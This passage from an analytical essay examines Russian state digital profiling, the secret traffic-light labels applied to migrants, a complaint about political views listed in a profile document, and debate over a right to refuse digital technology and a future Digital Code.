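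It is unclear how far the traffic light is a predictive score. A red label for a wanted person records a fact, and a yellow one might mean only that a visa is about to expire. Troitsky thinks a yellow label might also reflect contact with human rights groups or comments on social media, but he acknowledges that no outsider knows the criteria. The best evidence for his reading is that in 2020, by his account, the Interior Ministry called the idea a "rating of social trust" for migrants. The secrecy is harmful either way, because a person with a yellow label cannot tell whether to renew a document or stop giving interviews.

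The citizens' digital profile does not produce these labels. Neither Troitsky's interview nor Memorial's summary names the population register as a source, though the tax service, which operates that register, is among the agencies that supply data. Memorial claims that both profiles belong to one project, the National Data Management System. Mochalov had already placed the citizens' profile in that project in 2021.

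A common project does not prove that the state will rate citizens in the same way. Troitsky infers that it will, partly because officials justified cameras and biometrics as tools against illegal migration, and these were later used to monitor Russians, first people in quarantine and then the opposition. He adds that Russians already face frozen accounts and travel bans over debts. These penalties again follow fixed rules and fall short of the "social trust" rating he expects for citizens. He also warns against overestimating the system, whose builders have run into delays.

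### Political views in a technical document

In December 2026 Kirill Goncharov, who heads the Moscow branch of the opposition party Yabloko, complained about the citizens' digital profile. He said he had found political, religious and philosophical views among the categories of data on page 160 of a technical document on basic scenarios for using the profile, which the digital development ministry had published in February 2021. Goncharov feared that employers and banks might one day request such information, and he doubted that consent would be voluntary if a service depended on it. He planned to ask the minister, Maksut Shadayev, to explain the entry and remove it.

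There is no sign that the profile collects, stores or transfers anyone's beliefs. Antipov, who reported the complaint, could not confirm what was on the page and found no public reply from the ministry by 3 December. The Bank of Russia does not include political or religious views in its examples of available data, or in its October 2026 letter about extending the list. The document is almost six years old, which makes an imminent plan less likely. A developer may have copied every category of personal data from the law into a template.

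The law generally forbids processing data on political views or religious and philosophical beliefs, but one of the exceptions is the person's written consent. Goncharov's worry about pressure is therefore reasonable, because a lender or an employer could make that consent hard to refuse.

The government can also extend the profile's list of data without a new law. Mochalov found that amendments in November 2020 and April 2021 had nearly doubled the list, and that no statute excluded any kind of data. He predicted that the list would grow, noting that it still lacked education and intellectual property, and both were added in October 2026. He thought it naive to expect the state to give up the chance to profile people, so he proposed a statute listing which data the profile may never include and which purposes nobody may use it for. Operators who profile people would also have to tell them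 so and explain the logic and the legal consequences. Such a statute could have settled Goncharov's complaint in advance.

### The right to refuse and the Digital Code

In 2020 Ashmanov proposed that people have a right to protect their digital identity, which he described as "essentially the right to stop using digital technology as such". In October he called for some kind of digital code to regulate the new sphere in line with such rights. Victor Naumov, a lawyer at the round table, also stressed the protection of digital identity.

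Ashmanov's known remarks do not make clear whether a right to stop using digital technology would guarantee a paper form or a human clerk for every service, or let people keep out of databases altogether. Guaranteeing a form or a clerk would help people without a smartphone and cost the state relatively little, but the clerk would still type their answers into a database, so it would not prevent anyone from rating them. Letting people keep out of databases would prevent this, but it would conflict with the compulsory register and make some services impossible. The state cannot, for example, pay a pension to someone it has no record of.

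Similar proposals soon appeared in official policy. After a meeting with the Human Rights Council, Putin ordered the government to consider, by 1 August 2021, a draft concept for protecting human rights in the digital space. The Kremlin published the order on 1 February. In March the Council's press service announced that the public and specialists would discuss the draft that spring, and that it could serve as a basis for a Digital Code. According to TASS (2021), the Council argued that digital development was well ahead of the laws protecting citizens' digital rights.

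Ashmanov's part in the draft is unclear, because TASS does not say who wrote it. He had asked for a code five months earlier, but the draft also had aims that he had not mentioned in those remarks, including national digital sovereignty and the protection of Russia's economic interests. These aims do not always favour the individual, since a state can cite information security to justify collecting more data as well as less. Putin had ordered the government only to consider the draft, so it was not obliged to adopt anything.

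Russia still had no Digital Code in December 2026. In June Viktor Vaypan, head of the digital law department at Moscow State University, said that work on it should be finished by the end of 2030, as РАПСИ's *Работа над Цифровым кодексом должна быть завершена до конца 2030 года* (2026) reported. In July another specialist, Sidorenko, urged the drafters to write the code as a whole, with scholars and practising lawyers, instead of sending experts separate articles, according to РАПСИ. Vaypan was still arguing for a code on 3 December, in the magazine Profil. He said that artificial intelligence agents can now act in the economy without direct human control, a different concern from Ashmanov's, which is with people who want to be left alone.

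Scholars have done more to advance the right to refuse than legislators have. In 2024 Mikhail Fedotov, who led the Human Rights Council before Fadeyev, published the results of an expert survey about it in *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий*. Another article that year, *Право на отказ от цифровых технологий в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, still presented it as an idea for a new universal right. Parliament has acted much faster on restrictions. Both chambers rushed the conscription law through in April 2023, and the Duma passed the "civil death" ban in its second and third readings together.

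Even so, officials still discuss the subject. In June 2026 Fadeyev said that digital technology and artificial intelligence were coming into conflict with some articles of the Constitution, and he called for a public debate, РАПСИ reported. In October the presidential administration and a state academy published an issue of their journal *Gosudarstvo* on the digital state. The newspaper Argumenty Nedeli listed the responsibility of algorithms and a right to say that "the system was wrong" among the topics of its report on that issue of the journal. This right is more modest than the one Ashmanov wanted, and it would not help someone without a smartphone. It could help with late appeals, provided that the restriction stopped while an official checked the complaint.
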